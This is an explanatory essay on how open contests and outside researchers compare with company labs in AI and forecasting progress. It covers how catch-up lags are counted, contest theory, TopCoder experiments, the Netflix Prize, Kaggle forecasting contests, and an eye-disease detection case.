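# Open competitions versus in-house teams as evidence on how fast distributed AI research moves

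## What is being compared, and how a lag is counted

Most of the AI systems that people use come from a few large companies, whose staff work with private data, private code and very large amounts of computing power ("compute"). Many other people work on the same problems in the open. They enter prize contests, publish code, reproduce results that a company has announced but not explained, and adapt models that anyone can download. Both kinds of work produce dated test scores, which can be compared to see how soon scattered outsiders match a lab's result and whether they ever get there first.

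The answer matters to forecasters because it helps show how much of AI progress depends on a few companies' budgets. If outsiders are quick and original, a forecast based only on those budgets will miss some of that progress. Governments have a more pressing reason to care, since a lag is roughly the time they have to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI that tracks downloadable models, lists an October 2026 report that one of them, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag for hacking in general. Such estimates also matter politically. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months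 behind, and that as recently as April the US government's testing center had put one Chinese company's newest model about eight months behind.

### Four kinds of outsider

Debates about "open" AI tend to run four groups together, and they differ a great deal in money and organisation.

Individual contestants work alone or in small teams, usually in their own time. They mainly gather on Kaggle, a contest platform that Google bought in 2017. Kaggle had about 10 million registered users and some 1,200 teams in a typical contest, according to Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2023) in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*. Academic groups have salaries, students and some shared hardware, and they routinely publish their work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's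 *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Individuals and academic groups are distributed contributors in the strict sense, meaning people or small teams with no common employer or budget who build on each other's public work.

Companies also enter open contests, but their wins are good results from in-house teams that happened to publish, and so are weak evidence about what scattered people can do. The chip maker NVIDIA reported that two of its employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, had topped the public leaderboard of the ARC Prize 2025, a contest on abstract visual puzzles. NVIDIA explained that the team used progressively stronger open-weight models to generate many practice puzzles before the test, then trained small models that could run fast enough during it. Another NVIDIA team won a Kaggle mathematics contest. One of its members said in NVIDIA's *Math Test?* that they would have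 been working on mathematical reasoning without the contest too, and the work fed into a model that NVIDIA released.

Open-weight labs are companies that publish the trained parameters ("weights") of their models for anyone to download, run and modify. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as examples. He separates them from groups such as EleutherAI and Ai2, which also release training data and code so that others can repeat the work. An open-weight lab is a centralized developer with a payroll and a data center, and it is poor only compared with the richest labs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the open-weight labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

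When Moonshot's Kimi matches a closed model, meaning one that its developer offers only as a service or not at all, one company has caught up with another. Headlines about "open source" closing the gap are mostly about cases like this. The confusion between companies' work and hobbyists' work goes back at least to Google's leaked "no moat" memo of 2023, which drew on what hobbyists had done with weights that Meta had trained. The groups also depend on one another. A contestant who starts from a downloaded model builds on months of a company's work, so the date of the contestant's result depends partly on when that company released the model.

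### How a contest produces a score

Ustyuzhanin and Carlens take their definition of a contest from the statistician David Donoho's Common Task Framework, which has three parts: a public training dataset, competitors who all try to learn a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each rule on test data the competitors have not seen and reports the score automatically.

Organisers normally provide a baseline, their own working solution that entrants should beat. *Challenge design roadmap* (2024) includes a sample timetable that allows three months for preparing data, two for the rules, and two for the baselines and the contest site. After a month of publicity, competitors have two months to submit entries and see how they score. The organisers then run the entries on hidden datasets and name the winners.

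During the submission period, a public leaderboard ranks teams by their best score so far. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so repeated submissions can make the rankings misleading. Suppose the task is to label 10,000 pictures yes or no. A contestant can submit many sets of random guesses, keep those that score above half, and let them vote on each picture. The combined entry will climb the leaderboard even though the contestant has learned nothing about pictures. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that the error of the usual leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They propose publishing a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. The error then grows, at worst, at about the rate of the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

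Kaggle limits how often teams may submit and splits the test data in two. One part is used for the public leaderboard. The other is used for the private leaderboard, which is hidden until the deadline and decides the final ranking. Other platforms do the same, and Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same split, with each organiser setting the proportions. A hidden test set here means a set of problems that contestants never see, used only for scoring. It works best when organisers use it once.

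The split between public and private test data usually matters little in practice. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied many Kaggle contests in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) compared the public and private scores of contest entries over the years and found an average difference of 5–10% of the public score range. But the exceptions can be severe. In a contest on forecasting Walmart's sales, many leading teams multiplied their predictions by 1.02 to 1.05, because sales had always risen in June and doing so improved their public scores. Sales did not rise in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, and others that had not used the multiplier gained 1,000 to 5,000 places. NVIDIA's puzzle team had a milder drop, from 27.64% on the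 public leaderboard to about 24% in ARC Prize's final results.

A public leaderboard score is provisional, so the private score of the same entry is the one to use when dating a result, even though nobody knew it on the day of submission.

Hidden test sets also become less reliable with reuse. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 organisers had reported roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden ARC puzzles. Although no contestant had seen the puzzles, each score revealed some information about them.

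### Counting the days

Pick a test and a score *s*. The catch-up lag for *s* is the date on which an open system first scored *s* or better, minus the date on which a closed system first did:

lag(*s*) = first open date(*s*) − first closed date(*s*)

"Open" needs a specific definition here, because an open-weight lab and a group of hobbyists will usually first reach the same score on different dates, and so have different lags.

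In this invented record, a closed lab releases models that score 60 on 1 January, 70 on 1 April and 80 on 1 July. Open models reach 60 on 1 March and 70 on 1 June, and no new open models come out after that. For each date, the last column shows the time since a closed model first reached the best open score.

| Date | Best closed score | Best open score | Look-back gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 60 | 60 | 59 days |
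| 1 April | 70 | 60 | 90 days |
| 1 June | 70 | 70 | 61 days |
| 1 July | 80 | 70 | 91 days |
| 31 July | 80 | 70 | 121 days |

The catch-up lag for a score of 70 is fixed at 61 days. The current lag, meaning how far behind open models are today, grows by one day each day the open side releases nothing better, and drops when a stronger open model arrives. It was 150 days on 31 May and 61 days on 1 June. Measuring the current lag only on release days gives a smaller figure than averaging it over the calendar, even from the same data.

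Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was 93 days behind, though neither model had changed. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had forecast a release for that date from a plot of look-back gaps on a single index. These gaps form a saw-toothed series, so a line through them depends heavily on where in the cycle it stops.

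A lag can also be counted from a different date. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. In the invented record that date would be 30 June, the day before the closed lab's jump to 80, so on 31 July this rule gives a lag of 31 days, while the table gives 121. The table counts from when the ability first appeared, and Epoch's rule counts from when the frontier moved past it. Epoch also allows for noise in the scores by treating an open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. This gave an average lag of four months for early 2026. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher would have given six.

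A lag is also easy to miscount when no open system has reached the score yet. On 31 July, the lag for a score of 80 is at least 30 days and still growing. An average of only the finished lags excludes it, and so leaves out the gaps that stay open longest.

### What makes the count too short or too long

The closed date is usually a release date, and labs have models before they release them. Raschka adds this caution to the figures, and Epoch AI notes that the top closed labs sometimes hold back their strongest systems for safety or business reasons. If the lab in the example had its 70-point model running internally on 1 February, its true head start over the open side was 120 days, almost twice the measured lag.

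This longer interval, called the diffusion lag, is close to what a government wants to know. It is the time between a capability first existing inside a lab and its being available to anyone who wants it. If the lab sells an ordinary ability, such as fluent translation, to anyone, the lag ends on the day the service opens, even without an open model. If the lab withholds an ability or blocks its misuse, as with writing attack code, the lag lasts until somebody publishes a model that has the ability and no effective block.

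The open date can also be too early. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in training data and developers can tune a model toward a test. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because open-weight developers tune harder for the public ones. An open model may therefore reach a score before it has the ability the score is meant to measure.

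Other things also lengthen the lag. A company may show a model before it publishes the weights. Axios wrote on 17 July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi was already in a public ranking, with the weights due on 27 July. Contests limit the compute an entry may use while it runs, so a contest score can be well below what the same people could achieve without the limit. A rival who instantly understood a new method would still need to train a model with it, for which Epoch AI's newsletter uses three months as an illustrative figure. Sometimes no outsider has tried a task, because there was no prize for it or it bored them, and then a long lag is little evidence of how hard the task was.

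A forecaster who wants to know how inventive outsiders are should try to correct the lag for their scarce compute. A government worried about spread doesn't need this correction, because a shortage of compute is one of the things that keeps an ability scarce.

### Matching and overtaking

All of this concerns matching a score that already exists. Overtaking means getting there first, which shows up in the formula as a negative lag. The two call for different abilities. When a lab tries to match a result, it helps a lot to know that the result is possible. Epoch AI's newsletter describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab's breakthrough leads others to pour effort into repeating it. A lab that is behind can also copy published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). According to the newsletter, copying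 and distilling mainly help a lab catch up, and only better ideas or data of its own give it a chance of passing the leader.

Outsiders can therefore catch up quickly and still never lead at anything. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes roughly this pattern, in which closed models keep opening up new and more valuable tasks and open ones remain in "perpetual catch-up". Fast catch-up should worry a government that hopes to keep an AI ability from spreading, but it gives a forecaster little reason to expect the frontier to advance faster, except where competition pushes the leaders on.

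Contest entrants can overtake in-house teams, but beating the baseline is not enough to show that they have. A baseline may be the best system that an organisation's own experts built over years, or one that the organisers put together in two months to give entrants a starting point.

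## What contest theory predicts, and what experiments on contests found

Contestants working at home usually know less about an organisation's problem than its staff do, and have less time and money to spend on it. The main reason to expect one of them to overtake the staff is that there are many of them and only the best entry counts. If 999 out of a thousand do badly, the organiser still has one good solution. Economists call this parallel search.

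### The best of many attempts

Suppose that the quality of each attempt is an independent random draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ. The expected quality of the best of *n* attempts is then

μ + *e*(*n*) × σ

where *e*(*n*) depends only on the number of attempts:

| Attempts | *e*(*n*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
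| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The gains shrink quickly. Going from one attempt to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.61.

If an in-house team makes ten attempts, a contest draws a thousand, and both sides' attempts vary equally in quality, the expected best attempts are equal when the in-house average is 3.24 − 1.54 = 1.70 standard deviations above the outside average. For example, on a test where the standard deviation is 5 points and outsiders average 50, the best of the thousand should score about 66. The best of the ten in-house attempts should match that if the in-house average is 58.5, which is higher than about 95% of the outside scores.

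The formula gives the score of the best single entry. The AI Mathematical Olympiad, a Kaggle contest, reports a higher, combined score that counts every problem any team solved.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that attempts are independent. Contestants who start from the same public code tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two attempts is 0.75, individual luck and originality account for only a quarter of the variance. The best of a thousand such attempts is then expected to be 1.62 standard deviations above average, about the same as the best of a dozen independent ones. Good public code also raises the average, which offsets some of this loss.

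The shape of the curve matters even more. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) replaces the bell curve with a Gumbel distribution, which produces exceptional results more often. The expected best result then grows with the logarithm of *n*, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 1.8 standard deviations. The expected best of a thousand outside attempts would then exceed that of ten equally good in-house ones by about 3.6 standard deviations, about twice the margin under the bell curve. For a new problem, nobody knows in advance how often exceptional attempts will turn up.

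### More rivals, less effort

The calculation so far treats the quality of each attempt as fixed. But people have less reason to work hard for a prize they probably won't win, and each new rival lowers everyone's chances. Earlier economists therefore advised organisers to limit entry, and in some models the best number of contestants was just two.

Terwiesch and Xu put both effects into one model. Its simplest case is pure trial and error, in which each entrant runs a number of experiments, learns nothing from one that would help with the next, and submits the best result. If the prize is *A*, each experiment costs *c* and there are *n* equal entrants who care only about money, each one does best by running

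*m* = (*A* / *c*) × (*n* − 1) / *n*²

experiments. Take a $10,000 prize and experiments that cost $10 each. Two entrants would run 250 experiments each, or 500 in total. Ten would run 90 each, or 900 in total, and a hundred would run about 10 each, or 990 in total. Individual effort collapses, yet the total keeps rising toward a ceiling of 1,000, which is the number of experiments that the prize money could buy. An organiser who wants only the best result should therefore let everybody in.

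Because of that ceiling, a contest based on pure trial and error beats in-house work only if outsiders can run experiments more cheaply. The organiser could have spent the same $10,000 on 1,000 experiments of its own.

In Terwiesch and Xu's model, contests do better when people differ in their knowledge or ideas. A large pool may include someone who understands the problem much better than the staff. When the organiser will only recognise a good answer on seeing it, as with a logo, many different proposals are worth more than one polished proposal. In both cases, a large enough pool can outperform staff who work more cheaply. Terwiesch and Xu exclude problems that are very complex and hard to divide into well-defined parts, because coordinating outsiders on them would cost too much.

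Later theorists have revised the claim about effort. In *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, Körpeoğlu and Cho corrected mistakes in the earlier model and showed that the strongest entrants may work harder as rivals join. With more rivals, the best of them is likely to be better, so a strong entrant has to do more to win. Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, found that when rare strokes of luck are large enough, even the total effort of all entrants can fall as their number grows. This complicates the case for open entry, because large strokes of luck are also what make extra attempts valuable.

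### A test on thousands of programming contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular contests, several hundred people tackle the same three problems in 75 minutes. TopCoder splits them into virtual rooms of at most 20, and contestants compete mainly against the others in their room. Room sizes vary largely by accident, because some people who sign up don't appear. This let the researchers compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, while allowing for contestants' skill ratings. Their data cover 9,661 such contests on 645 problems from 2001 to 2007.

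Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, compared with a typical room average of 283. Scores fell throughout the ranking, and by more near the top, with the 90th percentile dropping 9.4 points. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from no change, because the extra chance of an outstanding entry made up for nearly all of the effect of lost effort on the best score.

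The researchers then separated problems by uncertainty, using as a proxy TopCoder's labels, which sort problems into 16 fields of knowledge. About half of the problems belonged to a single field and usually had a standard solution method. In one of these, contestants had to work out how many overlapping playing cards could go into a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about passing and shooting in a basketball game combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

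The table shows how much one extra competitor changed the scores, in points.

| | Problems in one field | Problems in several fields |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score in the room | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Adding people made even the winning entry worse on routine problems. On problems that combined several fields, it made the winning entry slightly better and lowered the average by less. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically clear, but the 2.2-point gain is much less certain because the two estimates behind it have standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1 points.

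The study is also narrow. Nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, so it gives little direct evidence about going from ten attempts to a thousand. Contestants could vary how hard they thought, but not how many weeks they worked or how much they spent on computers. The problems were small ones that professional designers wrote for the contests. Real research problems are probably more uncertain, which would favour larger crowds.

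Room averages can also hide differences between contestants. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) followed 2,775 contestants through 755 programming contests and found that most did worse when they faced more rivals, while the most skilled did better. This fits Körpeoğlu and Cho's correction. It also helps organisers of open contests, since the most skilled contestants are the most likely to win.

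### The immunogenomics contest

These studies compare contests with other contests. Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues compared a contest directly with an in-house program in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (2013).

The problem came from immunology. The body builds each antibody gene by joining segments from a stock of fewer than a hundred, adding and deleting DNA letters at the joins, and then mutating the result. Researchers who read these genes need to identify the segments each one came from, often for 100,000 genes at a time. The benchmarks were idAb, which a member of the research team had written for this task, and a method based on MegaBLAST, a general-purpose sequence-matching program from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

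The researchers removed the biology from the problem before launching the contest on TopCoder. Contestants read about strings of letters, each made by joining one piece from each of three known sets and then corrupting the result. They had to write a program that recovered the three original pieces. As on Kaggle, the running scores and the final ranking came from separate hidden data. The score rewarded accuracy and speed.

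The contest lasted two weeks and had a prize pool of $6,000. It attracted 733 people, 122 of whom submitted code, making 654 submissions in total. Slightly under half of the submitters were professionals and the rest were students. None was a computational biologist, and only five described themselves as working in research and development or the life sciences. The submitters reported spending an average of 22 hours each, or 2,684 hours in total, so the prize money came to a little over $2 an hour.

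| Program | Accuracy | Time for a million sequences |
|---|---|---|
| MegaBLAST | 72% | 15,623 seconds |
| idAb (in-house) | 77% | 2,845 seconds |
| Best contest entries | 80% | 16 seconds |

The last row combines the eight entries that reached 80% accuracy with the three fastest, which ran in 16 seconds. Eighty percent was close to the highest possible score, because some genes had lost too much of the original sequence for any program to identify all their pieces. Thirty submissions beat MegaBLAST on accuracy, and sixteen beat idAb. Submissions at least as accurate as the benchmarks took 89 seconds on average, about 30 times faster than idAb and 175 times faster than MegaBLAST. The three fastest were 178 times faster than idAb and nearly 1,000 times faster than MegaBLAST.

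In the bell-curve model, a program that 16 of 122 entries beat is about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average entry. The expected best of 122 attempts is about 2.6 standard deviations above average, so an outside win on accuracy was likely. The ceiling on accuracy limited that win to only three percentage points, and another thousand entrants could hardly have increased it.

The gain in speed came from bringing in people who knew how to write very fast code, a skill that biologists seldom need. Three computer scientists who reviewed the submissions found ten basic techniques, used in 89 different combinations. Submissions that used more of the techniques scored higher. The in-house program used three of the ten, and neither benchmark used the special processor instructions that let a computer handle up to 16 characters at once. Expertise mattered at least as much as luck, which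 is one of the cases where Terwiesch and Xu expect a contest to do well.

This is strong evidence that a crowd can beat a specialist's tool quickly and cheaply, but the tool was an undemanding benchmark. A single team had written it for its own research, and MegaBLAST wasn't designed for this task. The researchers also chose a problem that they could restate in general terms and score automatically. The test sequences were simulated, so the scorers knew the right answers. Lakhani and colleagues disclosed that one of them worked for TopCoder and that another was its paid consultant when the contest ran. The comparison itself is still hard to dispute, because it rests on timed runs of the programs on an ordinary desktop computer.

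### Whether a leaderboard helps

In theory, a public leaderboard could raise or lower effort, because a person who is far behind may give up and one who is close to the lead may work harder. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2021) studied this question with data from 57 Kaggle contests, which averaged 894 teams and about $30,000 in prizes.

Both reactions appear in the data. The further a team was behind the leader, the more likely its latest submission was to be its last, though this relationship was much weaker among teams that finished in the top quarter. After someone made a large jump at the top of the leaderboard, total submissions fell by about 2%, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more.

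All of the Kaggle contests in the data had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall could not compare them with contests that lacked one. Instead, they built a model in which a team decides after each submission whether another is worth the cost, fitted it to the data, and simulated the same contests with the leaderboard hidden. On average, the visible leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the top score by 1.7%, but it lowered the top score in about a fifth of the contests. The benefit was larger when a submission cost more relative to the prize and when strong teams' scores varied more, as they tend to when there are many plausible ways to approach a problem.

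Results from a simulation depend on the model behind it, so the two economists also ran an experiment. They set up 44 Kaggle contests for students at the University of Illinois and hid the leaderboard in half of them, chosen at random. The contests with a leaderboard again drew more submissions and had higher top scores.

The Kaggle data also show that the best-of-*n* account is too simple. Around 40% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between teams, and a team's later submissions were only slightly better than its earlier ones. Much of the benefit of a large field therefore comes from finding a few very able teams, and another thousand average entrants would add little.

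Lemus and Marshall also estimate that in most of the contests the entrants' combined costs were higher than the prize. They attribute this to a race in which competition drives people to spend too much. People who cared only about the money and judged their chances correctly would not do that, so reputation and enjoyment probably play a part. TopCoder's regular contests support this, since only about a third paid cash, extra rivals had much the same effect in those that didn't, and companies such as Google and Facebook encouraged some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating. An organiser may therefore get more work from a contest than its prize would buy, which lets a contest beat in-house work even when the task is pure trial and error.

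### Research that does not fit the model

The model counts attempts that people can make in parallel, but much research consists of steps that depend on one another. A project might have ten stages, each of which can start only when the previous one is finished. Suppose a stage takes a capable person 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days. One person would need about 300 days. The fastest of a thousand people working separately would need about 240, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over ten stages. If the first person to finish each stage published the result and everyone continued from there, the project would take about 105 days.

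The thousand people are much faster in the second case only because they share their work, and a contest that pays the winner at the end gives them a reason not to share. Sharing within teams also helps. *Teamwork in Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) found that teamwork improves results overall, although forming a team is costly and only some partnerships are productive.

Expensive experiments limit the number of entrants. Suppose that one attempt costs $10,000 and the prize is $50,000. Five equal entrants each expect to win $10,000 and break even, and a sixth would expect to lose money. The best of five attempts is on average only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so an in-house team that makes ten equally good attempts has the advantage. Some people will work unpaid evenings because they enjoy it, but few will spend $10,000 of their own money on a hobby.

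The contest model therefore best fits AI research in which each attempt takes few resources, a program can score it automatically, and nobody knows beforehand which approach will win. Much of the work on finished models is like this, including writing better prompts, giving a model tools, and choosing among several of its answers. So are fine-tuning a small open-weight model (training it further on new data) and making existing code run faster, as in the immunogenomics contest. Routine searches for the best training settings also take few resources and are easy to score, but they are close to pure trial and error, and a lab with plenty of compute can run them itself.

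Contests are a poor way to train frontier models, because each attempt costs far more than any ordinary prize and depends on data and engineering that a company has built up over years. They are also a poor way to do research on private data, or research whose results take experts weeks to judge.

New training methods and model designs fall in between. An outsider can test an idea on a small model for a few dollars, so a crowd can try many ideas. But checking whether an idea still works in a large model takes a large training run, and even the search for new algorithms can use more compute than individuals have.

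## Prize and Kaggle contests set against an organisation's own system

Entrants in the immunogenomics contest beat a program that one research team had written for its own use. A system that a company depends on, and pays staff to improve, should be harder to beat. The Netflix Prize is the fullest record of outsiders trying to beat such a system. Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, opened the contest on 2 October 2006.

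### The Netflix Prize

A Netflix program called Cinematch used customers' one-to-five-star film ratings to predict what else each of them would like. The company's small research team wanted to try other methods from the academic literature, but academics had tested those methods on a few million ratings and Netflix had about a billion. Checking them all at that scale would have taken the team a long time (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, 2009). Reed Hastings, the chief executive, suggested a contest. He already knew the problem was hard, having spent the evenings of a skiing holiday writing models without success, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009).

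Netflix published 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films, and held back about 2.8 million more for contestants to predict. As on Kaggle, half of these (the quiz set) fed a public leaderboard and the other half (the test set) decided the prize. Entries were scored by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared prediction error. A lower score is better, and one large error raises it more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

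Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) report in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* that Netflix's own system, Cinematch, had an error of 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set. Predicting each film's average rating for every user gave an error of 1.0540 on the quiz set. Netflix offered $1 million for cutting Cinematch's test error by 10%, to 0.8572, and $50,000 a year for the best progress towards that target.

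| Date | Time since launch | Best error on the quiz set | Gain over Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2006 | 6 days | just under 0.9514 | first to beat it |
| 15 October 2006 | 13 days | about 0.941 | 1.06% |
| 1 October 2007 | 12 months | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
| Late 2008 | about 2 years | 0.8616 | 9.44% |
| Spring 2009 | about 2½ years | about 0.860 | 9.63% |
| 26 June 2009 | 33 months | 0.8558 | 10.05% |

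The leaders of the Netflix Prize gained about 0.7 percentage points a month in the first year and less than 0.1 a month after that. A straight-line projection from the first year would have put the win at Christmas 2007, a year and a half too early. According to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a Caltech article by another contestant, the slowdown was already clear after 18 months, when the gain was a little more than 8.5%.

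Noise in the ratings probably explains much of the slow progress at the end of the contest. People may give the same film three stars one month and four the next, so no method can predict ratings perfectly. Feuerverger and colleagues judge that a 10% gain was close to the best possible with these data. In *Big & Personal*, Netflix's own account of the lessons, Amatriain likewise suggests that this noise made the last small gains so laborious. A team inside Netflix with the same data would have met the same limit. The slow progress of the last two years is therefore poor evidence that outsiders had run out of ideas.

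Many of the late gains came from rival teams combining their predictions. Averaging two sets of predictions cancels some of their errors, even when the two are very similar. Suppose two teams each have an error of 0.8700 and the correlation between their errors is 0.98. The error of the average is 0.8700 × √((1 + 0.98) / 2), or about 0.8656. That adds almost half a percentage point to their improvement over Cinematch, a gain that took a leading team months to make alone in the second year of the contest.

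Netflix Prize contestants quickly learned that merging teams could raise their scores. In the last two days of the first year, the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second. Two other rivals then merged and tied with the leader, a group of three researchers at AT&T Labs. The AT&T group won that year's prize with an improvement of 8.43%, against 8.38% for the runner-up. It later merged with a team from an Austrian consultancy and then with another team, Pragmatic Theory. According to Netflix, the combined team's seven members first met in one place at the award ceremony.

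When BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the Netflix Prize's 10% threshold in June 2009, other teams had 30 days to submit better entries. One of them, The Ensemble, matched its final test error of 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement on Netflix's own system. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

The contest also encouraged sharing. Each year's winner had to publish its methods to collect the $50,000, and contestants traded ideas and code on a forum. One contestant, Brandyn Webb, described on a public website a simple way to run a method called matrix factorisation on data of this size. The method gives each film and each viewer a few dozen numbers and predicts a high rating when the two sets match. For example, one number might correspond to how comic a film is and, for a viewer, how much they like comedy. Webb's version alone had an error of 0.8914,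 about 6.3% better than Cinematch.

### What the prize beat, and what Netflix used

The version of Cinematch used in the Netflix Prize was weaker than the one in daily use. According to Feuerverger and colleagues, Netflix normally gave Cinematch other information about its customers, which improved its predictions substantially, but trained the contest version on ratings alone. The contestants who beat Cinematch in the first week therefore beat Netflix's method on equal data. The published scores don't include the full system, so they can't show when contestants passed it. The rules did let contestants use outside data about films, but the leading teams found that it didn't help.

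In its press release on the award, Netflix described the achievement more strongly, saying that its own scientists had failed to reach a 10% improvement in a decade. But Netflix was praising a contest it had sponsored, and during that decade a small team also had to keep Cinematch running as the number of ratings grew. That record therefore doesn't show what the same staff could have done with three years and a million dollars to spend on accuracy alone.

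Amatriain reports that Netflix used only two of the 107 algorithms in the AT&T group's winning first-year entry, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. They were the two best, matrix factorisation and a small kind of neural network. Together they had an error of 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch, or nearly nine-tenths of the full blend's improvement. Before putting them into production, Netflix's engineers had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, with new ones arriving all the time.

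The final Netflix Prize entry blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of its new methods and concluded that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then the company was also moving into streaming, where it could see what people watched, and predicting star ratings mattered less. Forecasters who count the contest as a three-year effort could overlook that nearly all of its commercial value came from the first year.

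### Forecasting contests on Kaggle

Most Kaggle contests offer a weaker comparison than the Netflix Prize did with Cinematch, because the organiser doesn't publish a score for its own system. The usual substitute is a standard textbook method.

In an early case, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2011) tested established methods on 1,311 series of tourism figures in *The tourism forecasting competition*. On the annual series, they found it hard to beat the naive forecast, which simply repeats the latest value. Athanasopoulos and Hyndman then opened the problem to anyone on Kaggle, in two parts, with a live leaderboard and the right to resubmit. In *The value of feedback in forecasting competitions* (2011), they report that this feedback made the forecasts significantly more accurate. Baker and Howard (2011), in *Winning methods for forecasting tourism time series*, describe how a two-person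 team won, with the smallest error on the annual series and the second smallest on the quarterly and monthly ones. The in-house side of this comparison was a group of specialists who had already tried the methods in their own field, though they were comparing methods, not competing for a prize.

The M5 contest was much larger. Its organisers, led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, asked entrants to predict 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. It ran from 3 March to 30 June 2020, with $50,000 in prizes for accuracy, and 5,507 teams took part, according to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. The strongest benchmark was exponential smoothing, a method more than half a century old that forecasts from an average of past sales, giving recent days the most weight. The organisers chose their 24 benchmarks for popularity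 and ease of use, and did not include Walmart's own forecasting system.

The winner of the M5 competition had an error 22.4% lower than that of the best benchmark, according to *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020), a set of notes on the organisers' presentation. But only 415 teams (7.5%) beat the benchmark, and most entries were more than 13% worse than it.

| Improvement over the best benchmark | Teams | Share of all teams |
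|---|---|---|
| Any | 415 | 7.5% |
| More than 5% | 249 | 4.5% |
| More than 10% | 106 | 1.9% |
| More than 15% | 42 | 0.8% |
| More than 20% | 5 | 0.1% |

As a rough estimate from the table, a retailer that hired ten teams at random from a population like this one would have about a 54% chance that at least one beat the benchmark. It would need more than 800 teams for the same chance of a 20% improvement. Entrants shared some 650 scripts on Kaggle while the contest ran, so many of the 5,507 entries were variations on the same work.

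The 22.4% gain is also an average across twelve equally weighted levels of detail, from total sales down to one product in one store. According to the notes from the ceremony, the improvements were larger at the more aggregated levels, so a manager ordering one product for one shop would have gained less than 22.4%.

M5 is typical in leaving out the company's own forecasts. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six earlier contests, whose data came from companies such as Walmart and the drugstore chain Rossmann. They had to judge the winning entries against naive forecasts, partly because better standard methods couldn't handle the gaps in the data. Beating a naive forecast shows that a method is competent, but not that it is better than what the company already had.

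A contest on geomagnetic storms, which can disturb satellites and power grids, did compare entries with an organisation's own model. DrivenData's *Life beyond the leaderboard* reports that a combination of the top entries had 30% less error than the benchmark of the US National Centers for Environmental Information. The agency's researchers then worked with one of the winners to build the top two entries into an operational model of the Earth's magnetic field. DrivenData runs such contests for a living and picked this one as a success story, so it is evidence that outsiders can beat an official model by a wide margin, but not of how often they do.

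### Eye disease, with different labels and different scores

Kaggle contestants and Google researchers worked at nearly the same time on detecting diabetic damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye from photographs. In 2015 the California Healthcare Foundation sponsored a Kaggle contest on grading these photographs, with about 35,000 labelled images for training. The images came from EyePACS, an American screening program. Ben Graham, an academic at the University of Warwick, won in July 2015 with a score of about 0.85. In late 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported in the medical journal *JAMA* a system trained on about 128,000 images, many of them also from EyePACS, that scored 0.99 on a different measure.

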